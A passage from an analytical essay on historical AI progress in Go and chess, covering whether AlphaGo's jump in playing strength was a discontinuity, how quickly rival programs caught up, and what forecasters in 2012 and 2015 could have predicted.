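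Chess is a useful comparison because many more people had worked on it for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no discontinuity of more than ten years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress, and the hardware had also improved. This fits Christiano's view that well-funded fields advance more steadily. But it doesn't answer his question about neural networks, because most leading chess programs adopted them only after 2018.

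For Go, computer-go.info independently supports his account of investment. It lists corporate sponsorship among the causes of the programs' improvement, and names Google, Facebook and the Japanese media company Dwango. According to the site, cloud computing had also made it possible for an individual to hire a thousand processors for two hours. Large amounts of computing power were therefore available for a single match before AlphaGo, but the older programs gained too little from it.

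*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, gives Yudkowsky's answer that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to graph, but not at the time. In 2015, everyone who extrapolated from the record in Go used ranks or handicap stones. To predict AlphaGo from investment, they would have needed to know how many people and processors DeepMind was using, and how much these would improve the program's play.

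Yudkowsky and Christiano were mostly arguing about different quantities. Yudkowsky cited a break from trend in playing strength, which the ratings confirm, and Christiano cited one in investment, which also occurred. The hardware figures suggest that more computing alone explains up to two of the 5.3 ranks. The rest came from better methods, which DeepMind might not have found so soon with a team of two.

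### Programs that followed AlphaGo

One way to estimate how much difference DeepMind made is by how quickly other developers caught up. DeepZenGo, a Dwango-sponsored version of Zen with neural networks, played three even games against Cho Chikun in November 2016 and won one. In March 2015, Cho had beaten Crazy Stone after giving it a three-stone handicap, so the best programs outside DeepMind had gained roughly three stones in 20 months, nearly twice Grace's rate.

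Fine Art, a Go program written at the Chinese company Tencent, was stronger. In March 2017, 17 months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, it won the UEC Cup and then beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo in an even game.

These dates suggest DeepMind was a year or two ahead, but they are poor evidence of what would have happened without DeepMind. Silver and colleagues had described both networks, the search and the training in January 2016, so other developers no longer had to find out whether a value network could work. Companies also had a new reason to pay for the work. Later programs show how much easier it became to build a strong Go program once DeepMind had published its methods. Gian-Carlo Pascutto based Leela Zero on the AlphaGo Zero paper and released it in October 2017, with volunteers contributing the computing. David Wu developed KataGo, which can beat top human players, on computers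 his employer provided, and released it in 2019.

The later programs are better evidence for the earliest likely date. Copying a published method should take no longer than inventing it, so without DeepMind, a program of Fine Art's strength would probably not have appeared before 2017. How much later it would have appeared is unknown.

Programs that predate the publication are a fairer test. Darkforest was at 5 dan in January 2016, and Zen19X reached 7 dan the day after the announcement, too soon to have copied AlphaGo. Neural networks had therefore raised other developers' programs about one rank above the plateau, while AlphaGo was already about five ranks above it.

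### Sudden progress and missed forecasts

A large jump doesn't by itself show that forecasters made a mistake. Someone who gave a breakthrough a 10 per cent chance each year would have been surprised to see one in 2015, but the forecast could still have been sound.

The size of the surprise also depends on where the trend line starts. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2012 put the best programs at 5.5 dan and expected them to gain one dan a year. That trend would have reached 8.8 dan by October 2015. If Crazy Stone was still at 5.5 dan, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was at about 10.8, two years ahead of the trend. The version that beat Lee was about four years ahead. Much of the apparent leap in 2015 was therefore progress that the 2012 forecaster would have expected during the plateau.

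By 2015 forecasters could also have allowed for the policy network, since DeepMind had published one in December 2014. If they had guessed that it was worth two ranks, the gap to the top professionals would have shrunk from 6.2 stones to about four, and the wait would have been four years at Grace's rate or six at the average rate. They could not have allowed for the value network, because there was no published evidence outside DeepMind that anyone could train a network to judge full-board positions well enough to help the search.
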